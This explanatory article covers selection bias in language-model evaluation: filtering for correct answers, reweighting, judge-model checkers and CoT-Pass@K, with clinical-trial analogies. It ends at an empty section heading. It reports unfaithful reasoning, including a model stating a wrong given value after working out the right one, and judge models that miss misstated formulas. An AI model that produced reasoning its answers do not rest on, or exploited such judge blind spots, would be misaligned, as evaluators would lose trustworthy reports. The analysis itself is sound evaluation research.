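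Difficulty produces the gap in this example because it affects both whether a model follows the approved route and whether its answer is correct. This is confounding, in which a shared cause makes two things go together even if neither affects the other. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects*, a simulation study of clinical trials, gives a medical example. People who reliably take a new heart drug may also reliably take their blood-pressure pills. They would then have less heart disease even if the new drug did nothing.

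Confounding exists before anyone filters the data. An analyst who has measured the common cause can adjust for it, in the example by looking at easy and hard questions separately.

A filter creates collider bias when either of two different things can get a case through. Imagine 100 applicants to a theatre school. Half can sing and half can act, and the two talents are unrelated, so 25 have both, 25 can only sing, 25 can only act and 25 can do neither. The school admits anyone with at least one talent. Among the 75 it admits, everyone who can't sing can act, but only half of the singers can. Someone who studied only the admitted students would conclude that singing gets in the way of acting.

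Selecting for correct answers can distort results in the same way as selecting for admission. Suppose a model can derive the answers to half of 100 equally difficult questions and remembers the answers to half, again with no connection between the two. It gets 75 right. It can derive the answers to 50% of all the questions but 67% of those it got right, so filtering for correct answers makes it look better at reasoning. Comparing questions of equal difficulty doesn't remove this effect, because these questions are already equally difficult.

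A route checker can create the same problem. If a judge model passes solutions that are either sound or worded very much like the reference, the passing solutions with close wording will tend to have worse reasoning than the others that pass. This association would disappear if the evaluator included the rejected solutions.

### What filtering for correct answers does to a faithfulness score

Pan and Pan study the reverse of approved-route scoring. Some researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful using only questions the model answered correctly. They select questions by the answer and measure the reasoning, so the identity applies with the roles exchanged, and the gap is the covariance divided by the share of correct answers.

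Pan and Pan's tasks are arithmetic puzzles in which each step computes a whole number from earlier ones. The model first solves the original puzzle, and software records whether the answer is right. In a separate prompt, the model gets the same puzzle with one intermediate value replaced. The software recalculates everything that depends on that value, and the model responds properly if it gives the new correct answer. A third version, used as a control, has an edit that doesn't change the puzzle's meaning. Because software can calculate the right answer to every edited puzzle, Pan and Pan could measure the model's response to an edit whether its original answer was right or wrong, and compare the filtered score with the full one.

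| Model | Puzzles | Original answer correct | Proper response, all puzzles | Proper response, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

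The filter raised all four models' scores, two of them by a statistically significant amount. The most precise result is for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, which responded properly to 299 of the 515 puzzles it had solved (58%) and 208 of the 485 it had not (43%). In the pooled data, the odds of a proper response were 1.7 times as high when the original answer was correct. The filter also moved DeepSeek-v4-pro from first place to third, though the top three models' scores are too close for either ranking to mean much.

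To see how much of the gap came from difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the puzzles by the number of steps that an edit could change. Any covariance splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. In the invented benchmark above, all the covariance is between the easy and hard groups. For GLM-5.3, 3.1 of the 7.4 points were between groups, or 42.8% (interval 27% to 69%). The rest, within groups, is unexplained.

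The number of steps is an imperfect measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3's accuracy on the original puzzles fell steadily from 75% with one editable step to 30% with eleven, but its rate of proper responses fell from 92% to 32% at seven steps, then rose to 55% at eleven. When Pan and Pan grouped the same records by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share between groups was only 26.6%. So they call the 42.8% a description of the data and don't claim that difficulty caused that much of the gap.

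The measure also limits what we can learn from the gap. The test presents the edited puzzle in a fresh prompt and doesn't edit the model's reasoning on the first puzzle, so a proper response is a correct answer to a second, closely related puzzle. Success on the two puzzles is very likely related, so the result is good evidence that the filter shifts a score but weaker evidence about whether the reasoning is faithful.

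All the informative results come from arithmetic. On logic circuits, GLM-5.3 was right 99.5% of the time, which leaves a filter almost nothing to remove, and a small trial with graphs failed because most responses to the edited versions were empty. Pan and Pan say they did not test ordinary written reasoning, prompts in languages other than English, or settings in which the model's output varies at random.

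The experiments also did not establish collider bias in these models. Each puzzle came with a suggested answer, and a detector checked for signs that a model had used it. The detector flagged no cases in the main runs, but it can't detect a model that silently copies a correct suggestion, and 72% of the suggestions were correct. A simple formula for collider bias predicted gaps 6 to 12 times as large as the observed ones. The paper also works out when the filter would reverse the ranking of two models, but its example relies on extreme assumptions, and reversals almost disappear under milder ones.

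In a smaller probe, the prompt told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong. The model gave that value in all 12 usable cases, typically after working out the right answer. A filter that keeps only correct answers would therefore discard 12 cases in which the written reasoning did not determine the answer.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed ordinary written reasoning in 1,303 solutions to questions in logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Human annotators had labelled each solution as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 unfaithful solutions, 233, or 69%, had wrong answers. Based on the paper's counts, 26% of all solutions were unfaithful, but only 14% of those with correct answers were, so keeping only correct solutions would roughly halve the measured rate of unfaithfulness. Annotators may, however,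 have been readier to call reasoning unfaithful when it ended in a wrong answer.

Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found that the use of such filters varied, sometimes within one paper. Arcuschin and colleagues used only correct responses when they looked for shortcuts in competition maths, but used all the retained pairs of questions in another analysis. Bogdan and colleagues used correct solutions for one benchmark and a balanced set of right and wrong ones for another. Other papers filtered only their training data, or selected cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare methods, so we can't tell from their review how common each practice is.

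### The placebo that seemed to work

Medical researchers have long dealt with this kind of selection, because patients in clinical trials don't always take their pills. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, whatever they took. A per-protocol analysis keeps only those who followed the instructions. Conditional accuracy resembles the per-protocol analysis, since it keeps only the attempts that followed the approved route.

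Randomisation makes the full groups comparable, but a per-protocol analysis loses that comparability. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017) explain in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* that different treatments are hard to follow in different ways, so the patients who persist with one are unlikely to resemble those who persist with another. Similarly, if two models are each scored only on the questions where they followed the approved route, the two sets of questions are unlikely to resemble each other.

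The best-known demonstration is the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that tested several drugs on men who had survived a heart attack. One was clofibrate, which alters the fats in the blood. In 1980 the trial's research group compared the death rates of men who took their pills reliably and men who didn't, in a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, a 2009 commentary by Curt Furberg, gives the paper's figures for deaths within five years:

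| | Took at least 80% of the pills | Took less |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The top row alone suggests that clofibrate saved the lives of those who took it properly. But the men who reliably took a placebo did just as well, and the difference between reliable and unreliable patients was even larger in that group. About a third of each group took less than 80% of their pills, as Dodd and colleagues report, and over the whole trial 20.0% of the clofibrate group and 20.9% of the placebo group died. (The commentary gives 18.2% and 19.4%. These match the weighted averages of the rows above, so they probably leave out men without pill records.)

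The research group adjusted for 40 characteristics that the men had at the start, but this changed the differences only slightly. Reliable patients may have been healthier or more careful in ways that nobody had recorded, and some men may have stopped taking pills because they were getting sicker. A later aspirin trial showed the same pattern in its placebo group, where 5.1% of the reliable patients died, compared with 22.0% of the others. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a finding that people who took their placebo reliably also had better outcomes for motor vehicle and workplace accidents, a difference the placebo presumably didn't cause.

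An evaluator who reports only conditional accuracy has the top left cell of the table but no placebo group to compare it with. A rough substitute for that group would be a requirement that shouldn't affect correctness, such as numbering every line of the solution. If attempts that meet this requirement are more accurate than those that don't, compliance is partly a sign of an easy question, and easy questions may also account for some of the apparent benefit of the approved route.

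The parallel is imperfect because some route checkers, such as the no-false-step rule in the physics study, reject every wrong answer. The equivalent in a trial would be recording every patient who died as not having taken the pills.

### Scoring every attempt

The most direct remedy is to grade every answer, including those reached off the approved route, and publish raw accuracy beside the conditional figure. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every attempt wherever the evaluator can measure all the outcomes, which is the counterpart of intention-to-treat analysis. In the invented benchmark, raw accuracy restores the right order, with 76% for Model Z and 72.5% for Model X.

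It assumes that somebody can grade the off-route answers. If nobody does, we can only place raw accuracy within the wide bounds given earlier. It also assumes a rule for attempts with no usable answer. Pan and Pan counted missing responses as failures. When they dropped them instead, GLM-5.3's gap fell from 7.4 to 7.1 points and DeepSeek-v4-flash's from 6.0 to 5.2. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat scoring only valid responses as a test of whether the model handled the meaning of an edit, and counting invalid ones as failures as a test of whether the whole system worked, including the required answer format.

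Scoring every attempt can include cases that are hard to interpret. In Pan and Pan's data, the models responded properly to the edit in 38% to 51% of the puzzles they had originally got wrong. Some of those responses may reflect sound reasoning about part of the puzzle, while others may be coincidences. If most are coincidences, the score across all puzzles is too high.

Scoring everything may also fail to measure what the user needs to know. A patient who intends to take every pill, for example, wants to know what happens to people who do. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin A in 450 Indonesian villages, where a fifth of the children assigned to the vitamin never got it because the distribution system failed. The intention-to-treat analysis, which measures the effect of the programme as it ran, suggested that it cut infant deaths by about 40%. The estimated reduction was more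 than 70% among children who would have received the vitamin if assigned to it, which is closer to the effect of the vitamin itself.

Likewise, a compliance officer can't learn from raw accuracy how reliable the properly conducted checks are, or whether the route helps. An evaluator could test whether the route helps by giving the written procedure to a random half of the runs, leaving the other half free to use any route, and comparing raw accuracy over all the runs in each half. This comparison measures the effect of supplying the procedure, even if some runs don't follow it.

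### Reweighting by difficulty

When the off-route answers have no grades, an evaluator can instead try to correct the mix of questions with inverse-probability weighting, which gives each accepted answer a weight of 1 divided by the coverage for its kind of question. In the invented benchmark, Model X followed the route on 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, so each accepted easy answer gets a weight of 1.25 and each accepted hard answer a weight of 5. The 380 correct easy answers then count as 475 and the 50 correct hard ones as 250. The total is 725 out of 1,000, the same as the raw accuracy.

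This works only because the route makes no difference to accuracy within either group. If Model X's off-route answers to hard questions were instead right 25% of the time, its raw accuracy would be 62.5%, but the reweighted figure would still be 72.5%, because none of the accepted answers would have changed. At best, the reweighted figure estimates how accurate the model would be if it always followed the route, and only if the hard questions on which it followed the route are otherwise similar to those on which it didn't.

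Pan and Pan could test the method because they already knew that GLM-5.3's unfiltered score was 50.7%. Reweighting the correct answers by the number of editable steps lowered the filtered score from 58.1% to between 55.5% and 56.4%, depending on how they estimated the weights. The correction therefore removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. An evaluator without the unfiltered score could not have known how much bias was left.

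The Coronary Drug Project is a more hopeful example. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) used detailed records from visits every four months to estimate how likely each man in the placebo group was to keep taking his pills, given his health up to that point. The analysis then gave more weight to men whose behaviour was unlikely for someone with their history. A 2016 version of this analysis had reduced the survival difference between reliable and unreliable placebo-takers from 10.9 points to 2.5 (interval −2.1 to 7.0). The main estimate in the 2018 paper was 0.01 points.

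The later estimate is less impressive than it looks, because its interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2 points and so can't rule out a difference as large as the original one. The 2016 result is more precise, but it used a cruder measure of pill-taking that the authors no longer recommend. Together, the two analyses make a reasonable case that good follow-up records can remove most of the bias, but a benchmark with a single difficulty label for each question lacks comparable records.

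Questions can be difficult to label by difficulty. Using the tested model's own accuracy on each kind of question requires grading its off-route answers, and with those grades the evaluator could calculate raw accuracy directly. Human ratings and other models' error rates don't require those grades, but they may not reflect which questions are hard for the tested model.

Reweighting also requires enough accepted answers of every kind. If Model X had followed the route on only 2% of the hard questions, ten answers would have to represent all 500, and if it had never followed the route on them, there would be no answers to weight. Even at 20%, the uneven weights make its 500 accepted answers about as informative as 320 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot change the score when the checker rejects every wrong answer, as in the physics study, because conditional accuracy is then 100% at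 every level of difficulty, and so is any weighted average.

### Comparing models on shared questions

Another option is to compare two models only on the questions where both followed the route, so that neither benefits from an easier set. If Models X and Z follow the route independently of each other within each difficulty group, both follow it on 320 easy questions and 80 hard ones. Model X scores 86% on these questions and Model Z scores 88.6%, so the better model is now ahead by 2.6 points.

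Model Z leads by 3.5 points on the full benchmark. Its lead is smaller on the shared set because 80% of those questions are easy, and its advantage is greater on hard questions. Reporting scores for easy and hard questions separately would show this.

The shared set also gets smaller as more models are compared. Three models that each cover 30% of 1,000 questions would share only 27 if their coverage were unrelated. Real models probably tend to succeed on the same questions, which would leave a larger but easier set. Adding a third model can also change the result for the first two, because it can remove questions from the set they share.

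Comparing models only on questions where both followed the route is still unfair if a model's route-following depends on whether it can answer correctly. Suppose Model X still got half of the hard questions right, but followed the route only on the ones it could already answer correctly. It would score 100% on the shared hard questions, while Model Z, which follows the route regardless, would score about 55%. Model X would seem far better at hard questions even though it is slightly worse. A no-false-step check like the one in the physics study gives every model 100% on the shared set, so the scores can't distinguish between models.

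Tutek and colleagues applied a similar restriction in one of the papers that Pan and Pan reviewed. They measured faithfulness only on questions where a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. This differs from filtering for correctness, because the two answers could agree and both be wrong. It excludes every question on which writing out the reasoning changed the answer.

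## Checking written solutions against reference steps or with a judge model

Reweighting and comparing models on shared questions both assume that the checker's verdicts are correct. For written solutions, those verdicts usually come either from software that searches the solution for the numbers in a reference derivation, or from a person or language model that judges the reasoning. Both methods make mistakes that affect the score.

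### Matching values to a reference derivation

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) checks solutions by matching numbers. The benchmark, since updated with 2026 models, consists of 150 templates for exam-style engineering problems. Each template is a short Python program that draws realistic values, writes a question, and computes the answer and the intermediate values, so the evaluator has the exact value for each step. The draw can also change the method. For example, a question about storm runoff may involve one type of land or two, and with two the solver must first work out a weighted average. Gull and colleagues call an intermediate value a milestone if it appears in the reference solution but not in the question.

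An error in a template would recur in every question made from it, so after three language models had screened the templates, three experts in each branch of engineering solved one question per template by hand before seeing the reference solution. A majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that the models had passed. Gull and colleagues then revised the rejected templates until all three experts approved every one.

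The software first checks the final answer. It accepts a value within 0.2% of the reference. To allow for rounding, it also accepts a difference of one unit in the last digit shown, with a cap that excludes very crude rounding. The rounding allowance is slightly generous. In a question about queues, the software accepted 3.44 minutes against a reference answer of 3.45, although the unrounded value was 3.4475 and both experts who read the answer marked it wrong.

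The software then searches the whole response for each milestone. A number counts if it is within 0.5% of the milestone, either as written or after a unit conversion such as metres to millimetres. The search ignores what the response calls the number, which step it appears in, and the order of the steps, so a response can earn credit by coincidence. To measure how often this happens, Gull and colleagues compared wrong answers with the milestones of a different question from the same template. Depending on the model, 10% to 18% of those milestones matched by chance.

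A judge model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, checks the milestones that the search doesn't find, which are 11% to 24% of the total, depending on the model being scored. It receives the question, the response, and the name and value of each of these milestones, and labels each one as reached, not needed, or missing. Only "reached" earns credit. Milestone coverage is the average share of milestones that a response reaches, so it is a share of reference steps, whereas coverage (C) is a share of attempts.

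The scoring of one wrong answer shows the whole procedure. The task was to calculate the viscosity of a gas, and the reference solution had seven milestones. The search found one, written as 62.8058 where the reference had 62,805.8. The judge ruled that the response had reached two more, didn't need two others, and had missed the last two. The response scored three out of seven, or 43%, for its derivation and nothing for its answer, which was about three times too large.

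A valid solution can lose credit for taking a different route from the reference. Another question gave a formula for the flow of a fluid and asked for its vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at one point. The reference solution calculates two derivatives at that point, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. One model instead derived a general formula for the vorticity, 3x, and substituted x = 1.3. Its answer was right and its method was arguably neater, but it scored only one third because it never stated two of the three milestones.

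Gull and colleagues gave no credit for milestones marked "not needed" because doing so would have rewarded responses for the judge's leniency. In one test, they multiplied 88 milestone values by 1.37, so that no correct solution would contain them, and asked the judge about the altered values. It never marked one as reached, but it marked 22 as not needed. As a result of this strictness, milestone coverage tests for a prescribed route, and a low score may only mean that the model found another one.

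### Two models that tie on answers

Eleven models each answered 15 questions from every template, or 2,250 in all. Their final-answer scores ranged from 80.8% to 98.8%. The top two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, were 0.1 points apart, which is a statistical tie. Their derivations can be compared in several ways:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer score | 98.7% | 98.8% |
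| Milestones found by number matching alone | 90.3% | 86.1% |
| Milestone coverage, including the judge's rulings | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| Same, leaving out milestones ruled not needed | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Correct answers with a flagged calculation | 14.3% | 0.6% |
| Calculations the software could read, per response | 5.3 | 3.3 |

On number matching alone, Sonnet 5 leads by a statistically significant 4.2 points. The lead shrinks to 2.3 points and is no longer significant when the judge adds milestones that the models reached in another form. It almost disappears when milestones that a model's own route didn't need are left out. So Sonnet 5 follows the reference route more closely, but these results give no sign that its reasoning is sounder. The last comparison relies on the judge's "not needed" rulings, which are sometimes too generous, as the altered values showed, and can also be too strict.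 When experts reviewed milestones that the judge had ruled missing, they found in about a third of their readings that the response's route didn't need them.

Milestone coverage also depends on what a model writes down. When Gull and colleagues supplied the governing equations with the questions, coverage rose by 2.8 to 6.8 points for all three models they tested, although only the weakest model's answers clearly improved. Padding a solution with numbers hardly raises coverage, as ten extra values were associated with a gain of about 0.2 points.

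How missing answers were scored affected the ranking more than any of this. On 99 questions, the model GLM-5.3 used up its output allowance and returned nothing. Gull and colleagues counted those responses as wrong, which put the model seventh with 95.0%. Among responses that state an answer, it scored about 99.4% and came first.

*EngTrace* sets no pass mark for derivations. If an evaluator required every milestone, the vorticity solution would fail and some solutions with wrong answers would pass. Sonnet 5 gave only 20 readable wrong answers to questions with milestones, but in 11 of those cases its solution reached every milestone. Conditional accuracy under this rule would therefore stay below 100%, unlike under the no-false-step rule in the physics study.

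### Errors that the numbers don't show

The flagged calculations in the table come from a separate check. The software recomputes each calculation from the numbers printed in it and flags any result that isn't a correct rounding. For example, it flags a line that gives 0.92979 to the power of 2/3 as 0.95300, because the true value is 0.95263. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest rate, with a flag in 23.2% of its correct answers. An expert examined 189 of the flags and confirmed that 171 were real errors.

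Qwen3-235B also showed about three times as many calculations per response as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so it had more chances to make a mistake. But the number of calculations can't fully explain the differences between models, since Sonnet 5 showed only 1.6 times as many as DeepSeek but was flagged about 24 times as often. Letting a model reason before it answers can greatly lower the flag rate, which fell from 11.7% to 2.7% for GPT-5.4 on a subset of 450 questions.

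The flags on 23.2% of Qwen3-235B's correct answers do not show that those answers rest on bad reasoning. In a separate study, fifteen experts labelled every step of 300 responses from five other models. They found 178 incorrect steps in solutions with correct answers, and 175 of those were calculation slips. The arithmetic check also missed many errors, finding only 43% of the incorrect steps that the experts had marked in such solutions.

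A wrong rule can escape every numerical test. Gull and colleagues took 60 clean responses and misstated a rule, criterion or formula in each without changing a digit. One response correctly calculated the hydraulic radius of a channel by dividing its area (A) by its wetted perimeter (P). They changed the formula to "R = P / A" and left the numbers as they were, 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864. The numbers still match the reference and the arithmetic is still right, so the software caught none of the 60. In another 60 responses they changed one digit of an intermediate value. They then showed four judge models each altered step, and separately the original:

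| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

No judge wrongly flagged an original step, but the judges caught only 13% to 37% of the misstated rules. A student who learned from these solutions would learn the wrong formula, even though a sensible reader might forgive some of the misstatements as typing errors because the calculations beside them are right.

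### Human readers

Matching needs a reference that contains numbers. A proof or an argument may have none, so someone has to read the reasoning. In a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, human raters received a maths problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step with a major mistake, defined as a step that stated something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. For each model, they rated 200 solutions with correct final answers.

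Uesato and colleagues reduced the trace error among solutions with correct answers from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. The raters didn't always agree, so the 3.4% figure becomes 0% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% if one is enough.

Uesato and colleagues also found that a checker can learn something about reasoning from answers alone. They trained one reward model only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, yet its scores agreed more closely with human verdicts on individual steps than with those answer labels. A model trained on final answers alone had a trace error of 12.4%, even when a reward model picked its best solutions. Training against the reward model's scores instead lowered this to 5.5%, although disagreements among the raters leave wide, overlapping ranges around both figures. The researchers warn that the reward model's behaviour may be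 specific to their set of grade-school problems.

### CoT-Pass@K

Human reading is too slow for hundreds of thousands of solutions, so researchers now often use a model as the judge. One measure that uses a model judge came out of a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model new reasoning or only makes it quicker to find solutions it could already produce. In this training, the model attempts a question many times and receives a reward whenever software confirms the final answer.

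The usual evidence is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models score higher when K is small, but that the original models overtake them when K is large. They concluded that the correct reasoning was already in the original models and that training made it easier to sample while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve.

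Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the original models' successes after many attempts were lucky. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Their new measure, CoT-Pass@K, therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct.

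Suppose a model makes G attempts at a question, c of them have the right answer, and d have the right answer with correct reasoning. Then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − c choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − d choose K) / (G choose K)

Each fraction is the chance that K attempts drawn from the G include no success. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions. If four of ten attempts reach the right answer and one of those four has sound reasoning, Pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%, while CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Pass@1 is 40% and CoT-Pass@1 is 10%, which is joint accuracy with the judge as checker. The ratio d/c, here 25%, is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

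The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. Wen and colleagues gave it the problem and the solution but no reference. They prompted it to examine each step, list and classify any errors "even if the final answer is correct", and finish with a yes or no. They ran it three times on every solution and reported three versions of the score, which required one, two or all three verdicts to be positive.

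One rejected solution shows how a model can reach the correct answer by luck. The problem concerns all rhombuses with corners on a certain hyperbola and diagonals that cross at the origin. The original model wrongly stated that the rhombus must be a square, then placed the crossing point away from the origin, and still got the correct answer, 480.

### What the judge changed in the dispute

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained with verifiable rewards. On Pass@K, the original model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out too late to be in the original model's training data.

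The gap was much less visible on two easier maths benchmarks, and on a third with many physics problems the training brought no improvement. The 2025 paper nevertheless blamed Pass@K itself. The conference version, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), makes a narrower claim. It calls Pass@K reliable for programming, where software runs the code and guessing is hard. It also adds a contrary result, in which further training gave a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one no distinct advantage in maths at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. Using the judge therefore reversed the conclusion for one pair of models on two exam papers, which refutes the general claim that such training never adds anything but doesn't establish that it usually does.

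Even this result is only as reliable as the judge, and Wen and colleagues name their reliance on it as a key limitation. They checked by hand some questions on which a model occasionally got the right answer but the judge rejected all of its reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. They give no error rate for the solutions the judge accepted. A lenient judge is the lesser worry because it would tend to narrow the gap. At K = 1,024, it would need to pass only one lucky solution to credit the original model with a question. An overly strict judge could widen the gap. The prompt lists missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so if the original model wrote terser solutions, part of the gap could reflect how fully each model explains its reasoning.

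Another result raises the same doubt. Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of the original model on solutions from different stages of the reinforcement learning. Solutions from later stages, including those in which the judge had found errors, generally produced better models. Many of those errors must have been minor, or the judge was wrong about them.

The papers also explain why rewarding answers alone could improve reasoning. The training method adjusts each solution's reward by subtracting the average for the group of solutions to the same question and dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average adjusted reward is then (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a sound solution and −p(α − β)/σ for an unsound one. As long as α is greater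 than β, training favours sound reasoning on average.

Once every solution in a group has the right answer, they all receive the same reward, whether or not their reasoning is sound, and the model learns nothing more from that question. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model got almost every answer right on most training questions after 400 steps. But on the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the solutions with correct answers.

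*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) addresses lucky guesses without judging any reasoning, by counting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. On one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, a model without the extra training solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. On a range of problems unlike those used in training, it succeeded in at least a fifth of its attempts on 14.9% of problems, but in at least four fifths on only 1.1%. After training with a common method, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. The measure costs less than running a judge, and the results support the view that Pass@K at large K overstates the ability of the untrained model. However, a model that reliably reaches right answers by a bad method would still score well.

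### How many correct answers have flawed reasoning

Estimates of how often correct answers rest on flawed steps vary widely. Gull and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which as many as half of models' correct answers in competition maths rested on erroneous steps. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the share was 16%, and few of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. The estimates differ partly because the models and the difficulty of the problems differed, and partly because the studies differed in what they counted as a flaw.

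In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a study for the 2026 ICLR conference, one model attempted 160 ConceptARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples, three times each. A second model read only the reasoning and scored whether the first had understood the concept. This score disagreed with the correctness of the answer in 38% of the 480 evaluations. The disagreements include right answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers where the model had understood the rule. In the notation used here, the 38% is (A − J) + (C − J), and only A − J counts off-route correct answers. The study also reports 34% inconsistency across repeated attempts, so a single attempt per puzzle would give an unreliable estimate of either term.

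### What checker errors do to the score

Suppose that 80% of a model's correct answers have sound reasoning, and that the checker passes 90% of the sound solutions and two thirds of the unsound ones. For 1,000 correct answers, the result is:

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 720 | 133 | 853 |
| Rejected | 80 | 67 | 147 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 853 correct answers that pass the check, 133 (about 16%) have unsound solutions. Without the check, the share would be 20%. The check removes only a third of the unsound solutions, and more than half of the solutions it rejects are sound.

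The two-thirds figure comes from the planted-error test, where GPT-5 missed 40 of the 60 misstated rules. With Grok 4.6's miss rate, the unsound share among passed answers would be 15%, and with Claude Opus 4.5's it would be 19%. These miss rates are for one subtle error in one step. Solutions with several errors, or cruder ones, should be easier for the judge to catch. If the unsound solutions contained only changed digits, of which GPT-5 missed 17 in 60, the unsound share would fall to about 7%.

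If a check has a pass rate of *a* for sound solutions and *b* for unsound ones, it multiplies the ratio of unsound to sound solutions by *b/a*. Here the ratio goes from 200:800, or 0.25, to 133:720, or 0.185. A checker that passes nearly everything has a *b/a* close to 1 and barely changes the ratio, however high its pass rate for sound solutions. The same arithmetic applies to systems that use a judge to certify some answers and decline the rest.

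Checker errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If 95% of a second model's correct answers were sound, the checker would pass 88.8% of them, compared with 85.3% for the first model. A real difference of 15 points would appear as 3.5 points.

An evaluator who knows a and b can undo the distortion. If the checker passes a share q of the correct answers, the share that is really sound is

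s = (q − b) / (a − b)

With q = 85.3%, this gives back 80%. But a and b are only 23 points apart, so small errors in either have large effects. With sixty planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's miss rate runs from about 54% to 77%. Across that range, the estimated sound share falls from 87% to 63%, even if the evaluator knows everything else exactly.

Running the judge three times, as Wen and colleagues did, helps only if its mistakes vary from run to run. If the three verdicts were independent and all had to be positive, the checker would pass 73% of the sound solutions and 30% of the unsound ones, and the unsound share among passed answers would fall to 9%. If one positive verdict were enough, that share would be 19%. But a judge that misses a wrong formula once may well miss it again in the same text, and repeated runs don't help with mistakes that recur every time.

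### Whether a correct answer sways the judge

These calculations all treat the judge's miss rate as fixed. If the judge were less likely to flag a faulty step when it recognised the final answer as correct, its miss rate would be higher for solutions with correct answers. Approved-route scores depend on those solutions, so this would matter more than a general tendency to miss errors.

Some results from *EngTrace* suggest this. In one scoring method that Gull and colleagues tried but did not adopt, a panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged steps that didn't match the reference. The panel received solutions with a correct answer but too few matching steps, along with a random fifth of those with wrong answers. Each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it was given, excluding those in solutions by one older model. That is much worse than the two thirds assumed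 above. At an acceptance rate of 95%, the checker in the example would pass unsound solutions more often than sound ones, and the unsound share would rise from 20% to 21%.

This is still weak evidence that the answer was responsible, because errors behind correct answers are mostly small slips, which are easy to overlook in any solution. The planted errors suggest a related effect on a smaller scale. The judges caught most of the changed digits but few of the misstated rules, possibly because they accepted a misstated rule when the number beside it was correct. They looked at one step at a time, so the solution's final answer can't have caused this.

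Human readers may have the same tendency. In the study of 300 responses, the experts' overall verdict on the reasoning almost always matched whether the answer was right, even though they had marked incorrect steps in some solutions with correct answers. The answer may have swayed them, or they may have reasonably decided that a slip without consequences doesn't make a solution unsound.

Some evaluators try to keep a correct final answer from swaying the judge. Wen and colleagues tell the judge to look for errors even when the answer is correct. The ConceptARC judge reads only the reasoning, though written reasoning often reveals the answer. A direct test would be to give a judge each flawed solution twice, once with the correct final line and once with a wrong one, and compare how often it accepts the flawed step.

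## Checking agents against a required procedure

An agent calls software tools, and a log records each call. Software can check part of the agent's route from this log without reading any reasoning, so a correct final answer can't bias the check. The simplest checker compares the logged tools with a list of expected tools after the run. A stricter checker, called a rule engine, tracks a simulated world and tests each action against written rules as the agent takes it. Rules about what an agent tells a customer are harder to program, so evaluators usually still give those to a judge model, which can compare the agent's statements with the logged tool results.

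### What a completion mark leaves out

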